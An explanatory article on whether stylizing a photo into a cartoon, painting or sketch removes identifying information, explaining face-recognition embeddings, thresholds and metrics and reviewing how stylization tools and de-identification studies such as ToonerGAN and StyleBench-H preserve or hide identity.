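# Does artistic transformation of a photo remove identifying information?

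## How face recognition works, and what "anonymous" would mean

Stylization redraws a photograph in an artistic style, such as a cartoon, an anime portrait, a painting or a pencil sketch. Phone apps and AI assistants can do this in seconds. Whether the result is anonymous depends on how much identifying detail remains and who is trying to identify the person, not just on whether it still looks like a photograph.

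Suppose a woman uploads a selfie to an avatar app and gets back a cartoon of herself. The company deletes the selfie, keeps the cartoon as "anonymized" data and later wants to train an image model on it. Prisma Labs' *Lensa App Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a process that is similar in many ways. A user uploads 10 to 20 photos, and the company retrains a copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion on them to make the avatars. It then immediately deletes the photos and the retrained copy, but keeps the avatars until the user removes them or closes the account. It also holds an email address for the account and may collect the phone's IP address and device identifier. Unlike the imagined company, Prisma Labs does not call the avatars anonymous in the policy, and it states that it does not use personal data to train separate AI products.

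### From a face to a list of numbers

A face recognizer turns a face image into a list of numbers so that images of the same person get similar lists. The software first finds the face in the picture. It then rotates and scales the face until the eyes and mouth are in standard positions, passes the crop through a neural network that outputs the numbers, and compares them with numbers from other pictures. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial recognition*, traces the usual summary of these steps (detect, align, represent, classify) to a 2014 paper from Facebook. A drawing can make the software fail at any step. If the detector finds no face in a loose pencil sketch, the software has nothing to compare. A tester who excludes such pictures will report a different figure from one who counts them as successfully hiding the person's identity.

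Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 methods for hiding faces, name ArcFace as the recognizer used most in this research. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) locates five points on the face, uses them to make a standard crop of 112 by 112 pixels, and runs the crop through a network that outputs a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. The list can be treated as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and the arrow's direction encodes the person's identity. No single number stands for a feature such as nose length or eye colour.

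The network learns those directions by training to assign each photograph to the right person. The largest of the training sets that Deng and colleagues built themselves held 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Training adjusts both the network and one reference direction for each person. ArcFace's contribution is to make the task harder by replacing cos θ with cos(θ + 0.5), where θ is the angle in radians between a photograph's embedding and the right person's reference direction. A photograph therefore counts as correctly placed only if its embedding is about 29 degrees closer to its own person's reference direction than to anyone else's. This draws the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and moves those of different people apart.

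After training, Deng and colleagues discard the reference directions and keep only the part of the model that produces embeddings. The finished recognizer therefore contains no list of names, and it can compare two pictures of someone who was not in its training data. Staying out of that data does not protect the woman with the cartoon, because an attacker needs only one named photograph of her to compare with it.

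The comparison is a single formula, cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (|a| × |b|)

|a| is the length of the arrow a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result, called the similarity score, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if each face had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the two images show the same person.

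An ordinary recognizer, meaning one trained only on photographs and used without modification, will output 512 numbers for a cartoon as it does for a photograph, provided the detector finds a face. Tests must show whether those numbers are still close to the ones it outputs for photographs of the same person.

### Thresholds, pairs and galleries

To turn a score such as 0.38 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system declares two faces a match. Raising the threshold means fewer strangers pass but more genuine pairs fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial recognizers, measures both errors by scoring millions of pairs, some of the same person and some of different people. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* gives the example of a phone lock, for which a good threshold might let in a random person once in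 10,000 tries. Researchers also usually choose a rate of false matches first, then find the threshold that produces it. *CLIP-FTI* (2025), a paper on rebuilding faces from stored embeddings, sets its threshold so that 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of pairs of different people pass, then counts how many genuine pairs pass.

Verification compares two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. An attacker who already suspects whom a cartoon depicts needs only this comparison to test that guess. Verification can also do harm without revealing a name, because matching a cartoon avatar on one site to a selfie on another links the two accounts. *Flux-Guard* (2026), a paper on shielding uploaded faces from recognition, lists such tracking across platforms as a risk.

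Identification is the task of someone who has the cartoon and no suspect. The system compares the unknown face with a gallery, a set of known, named faces, and returns the closest. Size works against the searcher here. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that at least one wrong person in a gallery of N passes the threshold:

chance of a false hit = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

FMR is the false match rate for a single pair. At the phone-lock setting of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% in a gallery of 100 people, just under 10% in a gallery of 1,000 and 63% in a gallery of 10,000. The formula holds for systems that compare the photo with each gallery entry separately, as most do. NIST notes that a significant minority work differently, and that some of those keep the rate of false hits steady as the gallery grows. An attacker can make the search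 far easier, without changing the recognizer, by narrowing the gallery from a whole country to the app's users in one town.

The person may also be missing from the gallery, in which case every name the search returns is wrong. The usual safeguard is again the threshold, which is fragile when pictures change. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*, fixed a threshold on clean mugshots and then searched with blurred and shrunken ones. At worst, the system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. Yet when ten separately trained recognizers all ranked the same person first for someone in the gallery, they had the right person at least 97% of the time. These were degraded photographs, not drawings, but the same ambiguity applies to stylized faces. If few of them pass a threshold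 set on photographs, the identity may be gone, or all the scores may have dropped together.

### Reading the test figures

Scoring four invented cartoons against photographs of the same four people shows how the common measures work and why they can disagree. Same-person pairs are in bold.

| | Photo of Ines | Photo of Karol | Photo of Ruth | Photo of Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of Ines | **0.31** | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
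| Cartoon of Karol | 0.08 | **0.44** | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Cartoon of Ruth | 0.20 | 0.02 | **0.27** | 0.16 |
| Cartoon of Tom | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | **0.24** |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. A TPR means little without the FPR, hence the phrase "TPR at a fixed FPR". Many face recognition papers call the same two quantities TAR and FAR. If the tester allows no false matches, the threshold must be above 0.35, the score between Tom's cartoon and Karol's photograph, and only Karol's own pair passes, which gives a TPR of 25%. If the tester allows one false match among the twelve different-person pairs, an FPR of about 8%, the threshold can drop to 0.23 and all four people match, which gives a TPR of 100% for the same cartoons.

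AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table has 4 same-person pairs and 12 different-person pairs, which gives 4 × 12 = 48 comparisons. The same-person pair scores higher in 45 of them, so the AUROC is 0.94. Recall@1 also needs no threshold. It measures search performance as the share of cartoons whose closest photograph shows the right person. Ines, Karol and Ruth are matched correctly, but Tom's cartoon is closest to Karol's photograph, so Recall@1 is 75%.

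A company could therefore report, truthfully, that three of its four cartoons fail to match at a strict threshold, while a searcher with the same recognizer finds three of the four people. Real tests have the same problem on a larger scale. Wei and colleagues give 0.1% and 0.01% as the common settings for the FPR. At 0.01%, a tester needs 10,000 different-person pairs to expect even one false match, so a strict figure from a small test is based on very little data. AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it averages over everybody. A value near 0.5 usually indicates good privacy, but it can hide a handful of people with distinctive faces whom the recognizer matches with near certainty.

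### De-identified, pseudonymized, anonymized

De-identification means altering an image so that a specified kind of observer fails to recognize the person. For faces, Wei and colleagues define it as concealing identity from an automated recognizer or a human viewer while preserving the other information the picture is meant to convey, such as an expression or a medical sign. Because the definition depends on the observer, a picture can be de-identified for one recognizer while a relative still easily recognizes the person.

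In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) describe pseudonymization as keeping some connection between identity and data, so that the data can be tied to a substitute identifier. If the avatar company replaces each customer's name with a number and keeps a table matching numbers to names, its cartoons are at best pseudonymized, however little they look like their subjects.

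Anonymization is the strongest of the three claims. It means that nobody can tell whom the data concerns by any means reasonably likely to be used, which is close to the test in European data protection law. To make the data anonymous, the company would have to delete the table of numbers, redraw the face so that it no longer identifies the customer, and deal with anything else in the file that does.

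### Who is trying to recognize her

Whether a face is hidden depends on who is trying to identify it, so the choice of observer can determine a test's result in advance. Hanisch and colleagues illustrate this with a method that cuts every face into blocks and shuffles them in the same order each time. A recognizer trained on normal photographs fails on the shuffled faces, which makes the method look excellent, but anyone who knows the order can put the blocks back.

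Most of the studies that Hanisch and colleagues reviewed tested against an attacker who ignores the transformation and runs an ordinary recognizer on the output. An older line of work calls this naive recognition and contrasts it with "parrot recognition", in which the attacker trains an adapted recognizer on images that went through the same transformation. For stylization, training images are easy to get, because the attacker can install the app and use it to turn photographs of known people into cartoons. Hanisch and colleagues think it realistic to assume that attackers will learn which method is in use, and compare the assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They also borrow a scale from research on disguising voices. An ignorant attacker knows nothing of the method, a semi-informed one knows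 the algorithm, and an informed one also knows its settings. For a cartoon filter, the settings might be the style the user picked and how strongly the app applied it.

Another attacker tries to undo the transformation, turning the cartoon back into something like a photograph and giving that to an ordinary recognizer. Hanisch and colleagues regard this as close to retraining the recognizer, but prefer retraining because it tests more directly whether identifying information remains. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who match makeup and anime portraits to ordinary photographs in *AIFR*, note that an adapted recognizer may produce embeddings that are no longer comparable with those already on file, so its owner has to recompute the gallery. Restoring the picture avoids that, but may leave some of the style in place or distort the face. Their own method corrects the features inside an unchanged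 recognizer, so the old gallery remains usable. They built it to screen online content against galleries of public figures, which shows that an "attacker" in such a test can be anyone with the means to recognize the person, whether or not they intend harm.

People can also recognize a face without software. Dai and colleagues observe that humans still recognize portraits altered in this way, and Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *StyleID*, built a benchmark from people's judgments of identity in stylized faces. Someone who knows the woman compares her portrait with only the few hundred faces they remember, and may have seen hers in every kind of light for twenty years. Yet Wei and colleagues find that only about 15% of the methods they surveyed include any study with human viewers.

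How easily someone can identify the people in the avatar company's folder of cartoons depends on who is looking. The company's own staff need no recognizer if the file names lead back to email addresses, and Hanisch and colleagues count the service provider among the attackers, along with anyone to whom it leaks the data. A stranger with the leaked folder and a free recognizer has a hard search. A firm that owns millions of named photographs and a copy of the app has an easier one, and the woman's sister may recognize her at a glance. The same cartoon could be anonymous to the stranger but to none of the others, so anyone judging the company's claim has to specify who is trying to identify the person, and what other information they have, before looking at any scores.

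## What each kind of transformation keeps of a face

The avatar company can learn a good deal about its folder of cartoons by finding out which tool drew them, before it runs a recognizer. Stylizers fall into a few families, each designed to keep certain parts of the photograph. To see which parts a tool keeps, the company can look at its loss, the number that training is meant to minimize. If changing some part of the picture raises the loss, the tool will tend to leave that part alone.

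### Neural style transfer

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, redrew photographs in the style of famous paintings using VGG, a neural network trained to recognize objects. Each layer of the network has many filters that respond to patterns anywhere in the image. The method starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels to lower two losses at once.

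The content loss ties the new image to the photograph:

content loss = ½ Σ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k in the new image, and Pᵢₖ is its response at the same position in the photograph. Moving an eye changes the responses at both its old and new positions, so it raises the loss. Gatys and colleagues compute the loss in one of the deeper layers, where the responses capture objects and their arrangement but don't determine exact pixel values.

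The style loss ties the new image to the painting. For every pair of filters i and j in a layer, the method multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

style loss of a layer = Σ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)² / (4N²M²)

Aᵢⱼ is the same sum for the painting, N is the number of filters and M is the number of positions. Adding over positions discards where each filter responded. Suppose one filter responds with 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another with 0, 1 and 1. Their G is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, and reordering the three positions doesn't change it. The style loss can therefore bring in van Gogh's brushstrokes without his composition. The full loss is α × content loss + β × style loss, with the style loss summed over five layers.

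Neural style transfer keeps a portrait's eyes, mouth, hairline and head tilt roughly in place, while the colours and fine texture come from the painting. Its content and style losses don't refer to faces, so any likeness is a by-product of the layout and disappears with it. Gatys and colleagues show that a strong enough emphasis on style leaves hardly any of the photograph's content. Zhu and Li, in *Face Style Transfer and Removal with Generative Adversarial Network*, also warn that rebuilding an image from deep features can distort a face badly enough to lose the identity.

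Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, made the process nearly a thousand times faster by replacing the slow adjustment of pixels with one formula inside a network:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is one filter's responses to the photograph, y is its responses to the artwork, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. The formula shifts and rescales the photograph's responses so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the artwork's responses. Positions with above-average responses still have them afterwards, so the spatial pattern of the face survives this step too. A second network then turns the adjusted responses back into a picture.

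### Cartoonizers built on GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The cartoonizers in this group build on StyleGAN, a face generator that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a portrait. Its low-resolution layers control things like the pose and shape of the head, and its high-resolution layers control lighting, colour and texture.

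Pinkney and Adler (2020), in *Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains*, used that division between layers to make photographed faces look like cartoons, which they call toonification. They took a StyleGAN trained on photographs and continued training a copy on about 300 cartoon faces. Then they combined the low-resolution layers of the cartoon copy with the high-resolution layers of the original. To toonify a real photograph, the software searches for the latent code that best reproduces it in the original generator, then gives that code to the hybrid. The result has the large eyes and small chin of a cartoon character but photo-like skin.

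This method has no loss term for identity. Likeness carries over because the cartoon model began as a copy of the photograph model, so the same code still produces a related face. Pinkney and Adler write that the identity "appears largely preserved". They judged this by looking at examples, without using a face recognizer. Only the code passes from the photograph to the cartoon, so a scar or mole that the code fails to capture will be missing.

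Later tools tied the cartoon more closely to the photograph. *Fine-Tuning StyleGAN2 For Cartoon Face Generation* (2021) adds a "structure loss", the squared difference between what the low-resolution layers of the photograph and cartoon generators output for the same code. *StyleCariGAN* (Jang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) swaps the layers the other way round, taking the low-resolution ones from the photograph model to preserve structure and identity, and only the high-resolution ones from a model of caricatures. But according to *Cross-Domain Style Mixing for Face Cartoonization* (2022), cartoonizers that train with a similarity loss between the photograph and the cartoon keep too much natural texture and fail on flat or highly abstract cartoon faces.

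### The identity loss

Some stylizers measure likeness with a face recognizer while they train. Chong and Forsyth (2021), in *JoJoGAN*, describe a tool that learns a style from a single example picture in about a minute. Some example pictures distorted the person too much, for instance by changing a beard, and for those they added this term:

identity loss = 1 − similarity(before, after)

The two inputs are ArcFace embeddings, and their similarity is the cosine from the previous section, so the example faces described by two numbers, which had a similarity of 0.96, would give a loss of 0.04. In JoJoGAN, the unmodified StyleGAN produces the realistic "before" face from a latent code, and the retrained StyleGAN produces the stylized "after" face from the same code.

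Lowering this loss raises the similarity score, so training a tool this way in effect optimizes it to keep faces recognizable. *Pastiche Master* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) includes the identity loss in the content loss for DualStyleGAN, which copies the style of a chosen artwork onto a face. A large part of preserving "content" in that system is therefore keeping the person recognizable to software. ToonerGAN, a cartoonizer meant to hide people from recognizers, reverses the sign of the loss.

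Many stylizers omit the identity loss or use it sparingly. Chong and Forsyth apply it only for styles that severely distort identity. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shots Portrait Generation with Style Enhancement and Identity Preservation*, found that their portraits' skin colour and facial features drifted toward those in the style pictures during training. To counter this, they added a loss that penalizes general visual difference from the input photograph and uses no face recognizer. With only one style picture, that picture's facial features strongly affected the result, so they recommend using several. A cartoon can therefore include some facial features of the person in the style picture.

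The identity loss also preserves features that people would not call likeness. Yun and colleagues report that ArcFace does not separate identity from texture and colour, so using it as a loss in JoJoGAN left traces of photographic texture in the drawings and sometimes added teeth. When they replaced it with StyleID, their own recognizer for stylized faces, 15 people compared 20 pairs of results and preferred the StyleID version for identity about 90% of the time. This small test suggests that a tool can keep a face close to its photograph by a recognizer's measure while people see a better likeness in another version.

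### Feeding the face into a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt. A prompt such as "watercolour portrait of a woman" doesn't specify a particular person, so a stylizer needs another way to give the model that person's face. It can retrain the model on their photographs, as Prisma Labs does for its avatars. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *InstantID*, describe retraining as accurate but slow, and say it often requires several pictures. Alternatively, the stylizer can compute a face embedding from one photograph and feed it to the model.

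IP-Adapter, an add-on for diffusion models, does this through attention, the mechanism by which each part of the unfinished picture draws on the input. Wang and colleagues give its formula in this form:

output = attention to the text + λ × attention to the reference image

The basic version of IP-Adapter encodes the reference image with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP mostly captures composition, style and colour, which are too general to identify a face. IP-Adapter FaceID therefore replaces the CLIP features with an embedding from a face recognizer.

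InstantID also uses a recognizer's embedding, and adds a second network, IdentityNet, which receives the embedding and a map of five points on the face: two for the eyes, one for the nose and two for the mouth. Wang and colleagues removed the text prompt from IdentityNet so that general descriptions of faces and backgrounds could not dilute the identity. They chose five points over a detailed map to avoid fixing "redundant facial information, like face shape or mouth closure". The points set the positions of the features, and most of the likeness has to come from the embedding.

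ByteDance's *InfiniteYou* applies a similar design to a newer kind of image model. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) leave the image generator unchanged and train a side network that uses the face embedding to add corrections to the generator's internal layers. The five-point map is optional, and the software substitutes a black image if the user doesn't want to control position. The researchers list insufficient identity similarity first among the faults of earlier tools, and they filtered the two million synthetic pairs used in the second training stage for close resemblance, among other qualities.

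InstantID and InfiniteYou keep a likeness without the identity loss. Both train on the ordinary objective for image generators, removing noise, and the likeness comes from the input. The first stage of InfiniteYou's training uses 43 million real portraits, each as both the source of the embedding and the picture to reproduce. The side network can therefore lower its error by using whatever the embedding reveals about the face. A tool can preserve identity even if its documentation doesn't mention an identity loss.

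A face recognition embedding alone can carry a great deal of identifying information. *StyleYourSmile* (2025), which transfers facial movement between people and drawings, describes Arc2Face as a diffusion model conditioned solely on these embeddings, with strong identity preservation at some cost to style. The embedding can also come from the same software that a searcher would use. InstantID takes its embeddings from a recognizer package called AntelopeV2, and Dai and colleagues used the ArcFace model from that package to match anime portraits, some of them made with InstantID, to photographs. For the InstantID portraits, the generator and the search used the same 512-number description of the face.

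*Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) finds that diffusion stylizers still often have difficulty balancing a faithful style with the preservation of identity, and treats "identity drift" as a defect to fix. Drift would help somebody who hopes that the portrait is anonymous, but it is an accident that developers are working to remove. Tools that swap in a different face, by contrast, change the person on purpose.

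### General image editors

People now do much of their stylization with general AI assistants. Yun and colleagues list ChatGPT and Gemini among the tools people routinely use to turn portraits into cartoons or paintings. The user uploads a photograph and describes the change in words, and the model redraws the picture. The model receives the whole photograph, so it can keep the clothes, background and pose as well as the face. How much of each it keeps can vary with the wording of the request.

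A finished drawing does not show which of these details the model's training favoured. If an assistant made the drawing, the company in the example would have to test pictures from that product and version, made with the prompts its users typed.

In a small study, Yun and colleagues used FLUX.1 Kontext, another model that edits photographs on request, to make two versions of each source photograph in different artistic styles. They asked 15 people which version better preserved the person's identity, over 20 trials. StyleID's choice matched theirs in 71% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That agreement would be unlikely if all the styles preserved the face equally well, so a result for one editor in one style is weak evidence of how well another style would preserve it.

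### Why the same strength means different things

Most stylizers have a setting for how far the result departs from the photograph. These settings act on different parts of the system, and a higher value increases the departure in some stylizers and reduces it in others. For AdaIN, *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) describes a setting that runs from 0, which reconstructs the photograph, to 1, which gives the most stylized image. In IP-Adapter, λ multiplies the attention to the reference image, so a higher value keeps more of the person.

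| Method | Setting | Effect of raising it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural style transfer | Ratio α/β of content to style | More of the photograph | Gatys and colleagues |
| AdaIN | α from 0 to 1 | More of the style | *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* |
| Toonification | Resolution up to which cartoon layers apply | More of the cartoon | Pinkney and Adler |
| JoJoGAN | α from 0 to 1 | More of the style | Chong and Forsyth |
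| DualStyleGAN | 18 weights, normally all 1 | More of the artwork | Yang and colleagues |
| IP-Adapter | λ, weight of the reference image | More of the photograph | Wang and colleagues |

Strength settings don't even use the same units across tools. Gatys and colleagues used ratios of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10,000 for their main pictures, but these depend on the sizes of their two losses and can't be compared with settings in another tool. DualStyleGAN's weights apply layer by layer, so a user can apply an artwork's colours at full strength and its face shapes at half. JoJoGAN's setting, α, blends the internal features of the original and retrained generators in the proportions 1 − α and α.

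Yun and colleagues tried to put IP-Adapter FaceID, InstantID and InfiniteYou on a common seven-step scale of stylization strength, from 0 (barely stylized) to 1 (the maximum). They showed people a photograph with two stylized faces and asked which was the same person. Removing careless answers left 4,315 responses from 72 participants. As strength increased, accuracy fell sharply for IP-Adapter and more gradually for the other two. Within a single tool, the effect of strength on accuracy also differed markedly between artistic styles.

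A statement such as "we stylize at strength 0.8" is therefore uninformative unless we also know the tool, the style and whether a higher number means more alteration. If the avatar company let its users choose the strength, its folder may hold both barely altered portraits and portraits that keep little of the person, and an average over the folder would hide the difference.

### Which features change and which survive

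Colour and surface texture are the most likely to be lost. Neural style transfer is designed to take them from the artwork. Zhu and colleagues describe sketches as keeping most of the facial features while colours turn grey or vanish. For cartoons and oil paintings, the tool has to learn new colours and textures while preserving the facial features. When Zhu and Li tried to restore photographs from stylized faces, they found the original colours hard to recover because stylization had distorted them. Fine skin detail, such as pores or freckles, is at similar risk because the style's texture replaces it.

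Yet a designer can choose to preserve colour. Chong and Forsyth trained two variants of JoJoGAN, both of which keep the photograph's pose and hairstyle while eye size and texture vary. One variant takes its colours mostly from the style picture, and the other mostly keeps the person's own. Toonification reverses the usual pattern by combining cartoon proportions with photo-like skin. Flat colours and realistic skin are therefore not reliable signs of whether a picture keeps the person's proportions.

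Whether a portrait keeps the pose, expression and hairline depends on how the tool uses the photograph. Style transfer preserves the picture's layout, so at moderate strength all three tend to stay, along with the outline of the head. In Chong and Forsyth's comparisons, JoJoGAN also keeps the input's pose and expression. A generator that works from an embedding is less likely to keep them. InstantID deliberately puts only loose constraints on the face shape and whether the mouth is closed, and InfiniteYou can run without any information about position. In such a portrait the woman could face another way, with a new haircut and a different smile, and still be recognizable, so hiding her original hairstyle would do little to hide her identity.

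Transformations also affect some regions of the face more than others. Dai and colleagues mapped where their method had to correct a recognizer's internal features to bring an altered face back toward its photograph. For makeup, the corrections concentrated around the eyes and mouth. For anime, they generally spread over broader areas, which fits a style that redraws the whole face. These maps are only indirect evidence of what a human viewer would notice.

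A drawing could remove the most identifying information by changing a face's geometry, but such changes can also emphasize features. Toonification pushes every face toward the same template of large eyes and a small chin. If two women's eyes differ in size and the tool draws both pairs large, some of the difference between the women may disappear.

Caricature works the other way. Jang and colleagues define it as exaggerating a person's most recognizable characteristics and oversimplifying the rest, and they trace the first automatic method to Brennan in 1985, who exaggerated the differences between a face and an average face. For any measurement, the idea comes to this:

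drawn value = average + k × (person's value − average), with k above 1

If the average nose is 30 pixels wide in a standard crop, then with k = 2 a nose 36 pixels wide becomes 42, and one 27 pixels wide becomes 24. The difference between them grows from 9 pixels to 18. The geometry has changed a great deal, but the identifying information has become easier to see.

Newer caricature tools are designed to exaggerate each person's own distinctive features. Jang and colleagues report that CariGANs compares the directions in which points on the photographed and drawn faces depart from the norm. WarpGAN trains its discriminator to identify the person as well as to judge the drawing. Their own system, StyleCariGAN, is trained to make the caricature match the photograph on 50 labels, such as "wide nose" or "arched eyebrows". It also lets the user set the exaggeration separately at four scales. A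 noisy or careless exaggeration could still hide someone's identity, but a good one emphasizes the features by which friends would recognize them.

Face recognition models trained on photographs respond to these changes differently than people do. Yun and colleagues find that such models can mistake a new texture or palette for a change of identity, and can miss a real loss of identity when the geometry is exaggerated. A cartoon may therefore get a low similarity score because of its texture or colors, and a high score does not guarantee that a friend would recognize the person.

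## Testing stylized faces with an ordinary recognizer

The most common test of a stylized face uses an ordinary face recognizer. The tester stylizes portraits of people they can name, then uses the recognizer to score how closely each result matches ordinary photographs. The avatar company could run this test on its own folder with a free copy of ArcFace.

The result depends partly on which photograph the cartoon is compared with and how the tester handles pictures in which the detector finds no face. Matching a cartoon to the selfie it was made from is easier than matching it to another photograph of the same woman, because the pose, lighting and haircut are identical. A searcher will usually have a different photograph. When the detector finds no face, Dai and colleagues crop the middle of the picture and give that to the recognizer. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026), a study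 of AI previews of cosmetic surgery, excludes such pictures, which were 11 of its 162 edits.

### A cartoonizer trained to defeat recognizers

In *ToonerGAN*, Thakral, Prasad and colleagues (2024) built a cartoonizer meant to hide people from face recognition software while keeping them recognizable to human viewers. They trained it on 23,000 portraits from FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs, each paired with a cartoon version made by the website toonme.com.

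Training had three steps. In the first, the network learned to copy the website's cartoons, using a loss that compares pixels and a discriminator. This is plain toonification, with no term for identity. In the second step, a StyleGAN2 generator took over the drawing, which raised the resolution from 256 to 1,024 pixels a side. The third step ran at the same time as the second and added the reversed identity loss:

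de-identification loss = −(1 − similarity(photograph, cartoon))

The embeddings in this formula come from AdaFace, a recognizer similar to ArcFace. A similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of −0.1 and a similarity of 0.1 gives −0.9, so lowering the loss during training pushes the cartoon's embedding away from the photograph's. Two other terms, one for pixels and one for general visual resemblance, keep the output close to the cartoons from the first step.

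For the search test, Thakral and colleagues used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs of 6,216 people, and CurricularFace, a recognizer that had not been used in the training. Recall@10 is the share of searches in which the right person is among the ten closest faces. For verification they used FaceNet, an older recognizer, on the 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs.

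| Images tested | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Mean similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.28% | 80.94% | 96.5% | – |
| Plain toonification (step 1) | 8.08% | 12.79% | 19% | 0.355 |
| All three steps | 0.015% | 0.060% | 0.9% | 0.104 |

Plain toonification, which was not designed to hide anyone's identity, cut the number of successful searches by about nine-tenths. The recognizer still succeeded in 8.08% of searches. If the gallery held one photograph of each of the 6,216 people, a random pick would be right 0.016% of the time, so the recognizer did about 500 times better than chance on ordinary cartoons. After all three steps, it did no better than chance.

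The reversed loss probably caused most of the final drop, from 8.08% to 0.015%, but the experiment can't confirm this because it compares the first step alone with all three together. The StyleGAN2 generator in the second step also redraws the face, which may remove individual detail.

Thakral and colleagues also measured the cartoons straight from the website and found a mean similarity of 0.344 to the photographs. Whether that counts as a match depends on the recognizer. Dai and colleagues set thresholds on FFHQ photographs so that one pair of strangers in 10,000 would pass, and got 0.30 for ArcFace and 0.43 for MagFace, a related recognizer. Individual cartoons may also score well above or below the mean of 0.344.

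The choice of recognizer can reverse the conclusion about whether a method hides identity. Thakral and colleagues ran the same tests on LIVE, an earlier method for de-identifying faces in video. LIVE seemed to give no protection in the CelebA-HQ search, where its Recall@1 was 76.38%, as high as for untouched photographs. But in the LFW test with FaceNet, only 3.5% of its same-person pairs matched, so it seemed to hide nearly everybody.

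Recall can also be low because the detector finds no face. Simple blurring gave a Recall@1 of 0.06%, but the detector found a face in fewer than 7% of the blurred pictures. It found one in 99.56% of the final ToonerGAN cartoons, so the searches on those failed because the embeddings were wrong.

### People could still match the cartoons

Thakral and colleagues then tested whether people could match the ToonerGAN cartoons to photographs. In one study, 15 participants picked out the original face for cartoons from 50 pairs and made no mistakes. In another, 50 participants each judged whether the photograph and the cartoon in 1,000 pairs showed the same person, and they were right 92.35% of the time. A third group labelled six attributes in 30 cartoons and were right 97% of the time for gender, 80% for race and 69% for age.

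Some participants said they had used other clues, such as the background. Thakral and colleagues take this to mean that people were not easy to recognize from the face alone. That may be right, but the use of other clues means that the pictures contained identifying information outside the face. The studies also seem to have paired each cartoon with its source photograph, so the hairstyle, pose and expression would have matched too. Matching two versions of one picture is much easier than recognizing someone from a cartoon.

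Even so, people matched cartoons that CurricularFace could not, so a recognizer's failure doesn't show that the identifying information is gone. The cartoon may still contain it in a form the recognizer can't use. The reversed loss makes this more likely, because it rewards any change that moves the embedding, including changes a person would hardly notice. Thakral and colleagues did not test an adapted recognizer on ToonerGAN's output.

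### StyleBench-H

Unlike ToonerGAN, most stylizers try to keep the likeness. Yun and colleagues tested ordinary recognizers on the output of three such tools, IP-Adapter FaceID, InstantID and InfiniteYou, using a benchmark called StyleBench-H. They started from FFHQ portraits, leaving out pictures with strongly turned heads or more than one person, and produced versions in ten styles, including watercolour, cyberpunk and anime, each at seven strengths.

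Seventy participants saw a photograph next to a picture they were told was a stylized rendering, and said whether the two showed the same person. Yun and colleagues dropped two participants who contradicted themselves on a repeated question, along with answers given too quickly or too slowly, which left 6,088 answers. They then kept only the pairs that participants had judged correctly and balanced the numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, for a final benchmark of 3,551 pairs.

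On this set, ArcFace reached a TPR of 0.76 at 1% FPR, and AdaFace reached 0.78. ArcFace accepts 99.7% of same-person pairs on LFW's ordinary photographs, so stylization lowers its match rate. But a free recognizer that had never been trained on drawings still matched about three in four of the portraits that people could recognize.

At stricter settings, ArcFace's TPR fell to 0.71 at 0.1% FPR and 0.65 at 0.01%. The last figure is less reliable because the benchmark has only about 1,800 different-person pairs.

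Yun and colleagues built two further test sets with 28 new participants. One used IP-Adapter to draw eight other styles, and the TPR for ArcFace was 0.85. The other used MTG, which adapts a face generator to a single example picture, and FLUX.2, a general image model. On that set the TPR was only 0.37 for ArcFace and 0.32 for AdaFace.

Yun and colleagues call these tools "unseen" because their own recognizer, StyleID, had not trained on them. ArcFace had not trained on any stylized faces, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.37 must come from the pictures themselves. One plausible reason is that the first three tools take a face recognizer's embedding as input and so tend to reproduce what recognizers measure.

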